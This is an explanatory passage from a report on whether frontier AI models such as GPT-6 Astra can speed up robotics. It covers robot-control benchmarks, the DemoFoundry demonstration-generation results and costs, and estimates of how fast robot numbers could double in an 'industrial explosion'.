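Michael doesn't claim that a leap is certain. Robots may need data that people can collect only by slow methods such as teleoperation. Coding agents are already very useful in neighbouring fields but haven't dramatically sped up robotics, and she thinks this may be evidence that robots need such data. Robots could also become good through ordinary data collection first, in which case frontier models would matter much less.

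Most of the argument depends on step 3. If AI only makes engineers faster, the benefit is limited, as the earlier formula for speeding up part of a job shows. Suppose a robotics team spends 40% of its time writing code and analysing results. If AI makes that work ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding and analysis would make it only about 1.7 times as fast, because the team spends the other 60% of its time running robots and waiting for parts. For a bigger gain, AI has to replace some of the time on real robots.

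### Can a language model control a robot?

*Project Fetch* (2025), an early experiment by Anthropic, tested whether AI could help people program robots. Two teams of four Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude took about half as long to complete its tasks, but one contest between two small teams is weak evidence.

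Controlling robots directly is harder for language models. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several simulated robots and a real robot dog. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* that, on a set of simulated arm tasks, the models made increasing progress on the separate steps but completed at most 5.5% of the tasks.

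Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. At each turn, the model received camera images and the positions of two robot arms and chose where to move the grippers, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. The researchers didn't train Astra on robot data. They compared it with 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard.

| Controller | All tasks | Open-ended tasks | Precision tasks |
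|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| DM0.5, the best robot policy overall | 19.3% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0% |

A 25-fold improvement between two models from the same company is good evidence for the threshold in Michael's second step. However, Astra had a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot policies didn't have. It was also much worse at precise work, succeeding in 2% of attempts to build a tower, compared with 79% for the best robot policy. The researchers stopped their tests on real robots after Astra's unsafe movements damaged equipment.

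Other frontier models show the same pattern as Astra. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark separate from the RoboColosseum project described earlier. Three of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored over 95% for following instructions. But all four scored between 39% and 47% for general manipulation, while the leading robot policies scored 63% to 66%.

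Astra does much better on RoboDojo when it can study the benchmark's demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a score of 81.9% under these conditions. The demonstrations are robot data, so this result doesn't support the claim that a frontier model can do without such data. Astra did worst on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own.

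Extra steps are also easy to allow only in a simulator, which pauses while the model runs. RoboDojo's normal step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computing. On eight real robot set-ups, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. One attempt to handle an object with a humanoid took over an hour. Long attempts also strained the hardware. A robot's overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers, and some arms shut down after touching the table or colliding with something.

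Language models are far from controlling a walking robot in real time. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot company Galbot, describes a 30-second simulation of walking that took 250 calls to Astra, at about 40 seconds each. The calls took 2.8 hours in total, so the model would have to be over 300 times faster to keep up with the robot.

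Michael expects frontier models to leave fast movements to robot policies until they can handle everything themselves, and early results support this. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports one RoboDojo comparison in which the policy π0.5 alone succeeded 7% of the time and Astra alone 16%. When π0.5 proposed movements and Astra corrected them, the success rate rose to 26%. Adding what Astra had learned from demonstrations raised it to 54%, but used about seven times as many tokens.

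A model can also write a program that carries out a whole movement, rather than choosing every step itself. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models this way and found that they succeeded less often as researchers removed human-written functions. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) instead has the agent write and revise its own tools, and check the result after each one runs.

### AI systems that train robots

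*Eureka* (2023) automated the writing of reward functions, the programs that score a robot's behaviour during training. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions. The system tests them with a separate measure of success, and the model uses the best result to write improved versions. This feedback matters because a first version may not even run. Each round takes only computing time, so the method can replace much of an engineer's trial and error. It still needs a simulator, and a better reward function doesn't correct errors in how the simulator models friction.

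A newer system, ENPIRE, lets coding agents use a similar loop on real robots. The agents reset the scene, run a policy, check the outcome and improve the policy. According to *Embodied First Exam* (2026), the resulting policies succeeded 99% of the time on dexterous tasks such as organising a pin box.

ENPIRE is evidence that coding agents have begun to help more than Michael's caveat implies. But the robot still practises in real time, so the agents mainly save engineers' work. HIL-SERL, which has a person correct the robot, was already nearly perfect at most of its narrow tasks. Removing the person would make it much cheaper to train robots for thousands of such tasks, but wouldn't by itself produce a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

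### DemoFoundry

*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of Michael's simulator idea. Its system uses GPT-6 Astra to write programs that produce robot demonstrations in a simulator, and a video model to make the demonstrations look real.

To train the video model, Astra rebuilt scenes from four public robot datasets in a simulator and replayed the robots' movements. The system compared the outlines of the objects in the simulated and real images, and Astra had up to three chances to correct a mismatch. This produced 1,884 pairs of simulated and real videos, or about 25 hours if each camera counts separately. The system then handles a new task in four steps:

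1. It receives a photograph of the workspace, details of the robot and cameras, and a written instruction.
2. Astra builds a simulated copy of the scene and writes a program that does the task. It tests the program and fixes mistakes.
3. The simulator runs the program with the objects in different positions, and the system keeps the successful attempts.
4. The video model turns the simulator's plain images into realistic ones. The robot's movements come from the simulator, so nobody has to estimate them from the video.

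Wang and colleagues trained π0.5 to put a can in a tray, stack blocks and put a pen in a holder. They tested each policy 30 times per task on a real two-armed robot.

| Demonstrations per task | Mean success |
|---|---|
| 50 from the plain simulator | 27.8% |
| 50 generated by DemoFoundry | 60.0% |
| 50 real | 62.2% |
| 100 generated by DemoFoundry | 77.8% |
| 50 real and 100 generated | 82.2% |
| 200 generated by DemoFoundry | 85.6% |

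The policy trained on 100 generated demonstrations clearly beat the one trained on 50 real demonstrations, but it had twice as much data. With 50 demonstrations each, the difference was only two successes in 90 trials. Wang and colleagues didn't test 100 real demonstrations, which might have worked as well as or better than 100 generated ones.

Whether the unequal comparison is fair depends on the price. Wang and colleagues estimate the average cost of a 30-second generated demonstration as

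cost = $9/N + $0.765

where N is the number of demonstrations of the same task. The $9 is what Astra's programming cost in their runs. The $0.765 is for images and video, and assumes 15.3 minutes on a GPU that costs $3 an hour. At 100 demonstrations, each one costs about $0.86.

They put a teleoperated demonstration at $2.42, based on $290 per usable hour. At these prices, the 100 generated demonstrations cost about $86 and the 50 real ones $121, so the larger set is also cheaper. But at the Chinese quote of $117 an hour mentioned earlier, the 50 real demonstrations would cost $49. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the video model, which a company would have to spread over many tasks.

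DemoFoundry partly supports Michael's argument. Nobody had to demonstrate the new tasks, and the result doesn't depend on π0.5's previous training. A smaller policy without any pretraining succeeded 46.7% of the time with 50 generated demonstrations and 48.9% with 50 real ones. But the video model learned from recordings of real robots, so the system still depends on existing robot data.

Both sets of demonstrations contained the same movements, so the improvement over plain simulation came entirely from better images. An ordinary simulator supplied the physics, and the tasks were short and involved solid objects. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a frontier model can work out how a plug jams or a shirt folds, which is a harder part of the sim-to-real gap.

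One of DemoFoundry's results also suggests that Michael's idea about existing video would be difficult. Wang and colleagues had Astra rebuild recorded scenes, and only 39.7% passed the outline check after three rounds of correction. Those recordings included the robot's movements and the camera positions, which ordinary web video lacks.

### Robots that build robots

Better policies make each robot more useful, but they don't increase the number of robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider production in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note. They argue that once AI systems and robots can do all the work in a factory, robots could build more factories and more robots, and production could grow faster and faster. They expect this "industrial explosion" to have three stages:

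- AI systems direct human workers. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could give them advice and reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output could rise about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving into manual jobs.
- Robots replace the human workers, and factories run without people.
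- Very small machines build things from the bottom up. Small things are quicker to build, so these machines could multiply much faster than ordinary robots.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later than a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Software research covers a narrower range of tasks, has much more data and avoids the complications of physical work. They also expect it to run more slowly, because a developer can start millions of copies of a new AI model at once, while building millions of robots takes years. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology takes one to four years to do so.

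### How fast could the number of robots double?

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates, both of which assume today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI labour.

The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Davidson and Hadshar write "bn" for both figures, probably by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) If all that output went into new factories and machines, doubling the stock would take 5.4/2.6, or about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.

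The second estimate is based on how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But new factories are expensive, and building them quickly costs even more, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Removing the cost of human planning and design lowers it to a year or less.

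Neither estimate is precise. Davidson and Hadshar give "on the order of a year" in their main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years.

The growth rate could rise as robots get cheaper to make. By one estimate, costs in the economy as a whole halve after about three doublings of production. The table shows how long it would take to get from 100,000 humanoids to a billion, which is 13.3 doublings.

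| First doubling | Growth rate stays the same | Growth rate doubles after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 years | 6 years |
| 2 years | 27 years | 11 years |
| 6 years | 80 years | 34 years |

In the fastest case, the final doublings take about three weeks each. A new factory currently takes one to two years to build, so the six-year figure requires a huge improvement in construction as well as in robots.

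Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce. Some readers who replied thought their estimates were too fast, and others thought they were too slow. Among those who thought them too slow, one pointed out that evolution doesn't necessarily find the fastest possible design. Others expected a superintelligent AI to go straight to nanotechnology or engineered organisms, without a long period of building large robots.

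Other readers thought the argument neglected energy and raw materials, whose prices would rise sharply if factories suddenly needed much more of them. A solar panel must run for some time to produce the energy needed to make another. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or used less. That is reasonable over decades, but opening a mine or building a power station may take longer than a one-year doubling allows. A reader of Forethought's later podcast episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, raised a similar objection about tooling and supply chains.

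One objection is that companies may build large numbers of capable machines before AI is good enough to run them. Tesla has already sold many cars that better software might turn into driverless taxis. If the same happened with humanoids, a software breakthrough could put millions of robots to work almost at once, without waiting for new factories. This is plausible, but few customers will buy humanoids until the robots can do useful work.

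### Limits that better software leaves

No AI, however capable, can deduce from a photograph exactly how slippery a box is, so something has to touch it. This limit may matter little for everyday tasks, because a robot can correct its movements as it goes. Astra can already do this to some extent. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues shifted each of its movements by an average of 10 cm in a random direction, it still picked up the object in three of eight attempts. Slow processes, such as the wearing out of a finger pad, are harder to measure.

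Proving that a machine is safe takes longer. Driverless cars would need to drive the 275 million miles from the earlier calculation even if they never killed anyone. Better software could find dangerous situations in simulation much sooner, but engineers would still have to check the simulator against real driving. A larger fleet covers the distance faster, so the speed of safety testing also depends on how quickly companies can build cars.

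Hardware takes time to make even if AI designs it instantly. In the earlier example of a robot hand, instant design would cut each redesign from 14 weeks to 10, so the team could try about five designs a year instead of fewer than four. The team would gain more from a simulator accurate enough to reject bad designs before anyone orders the parts.
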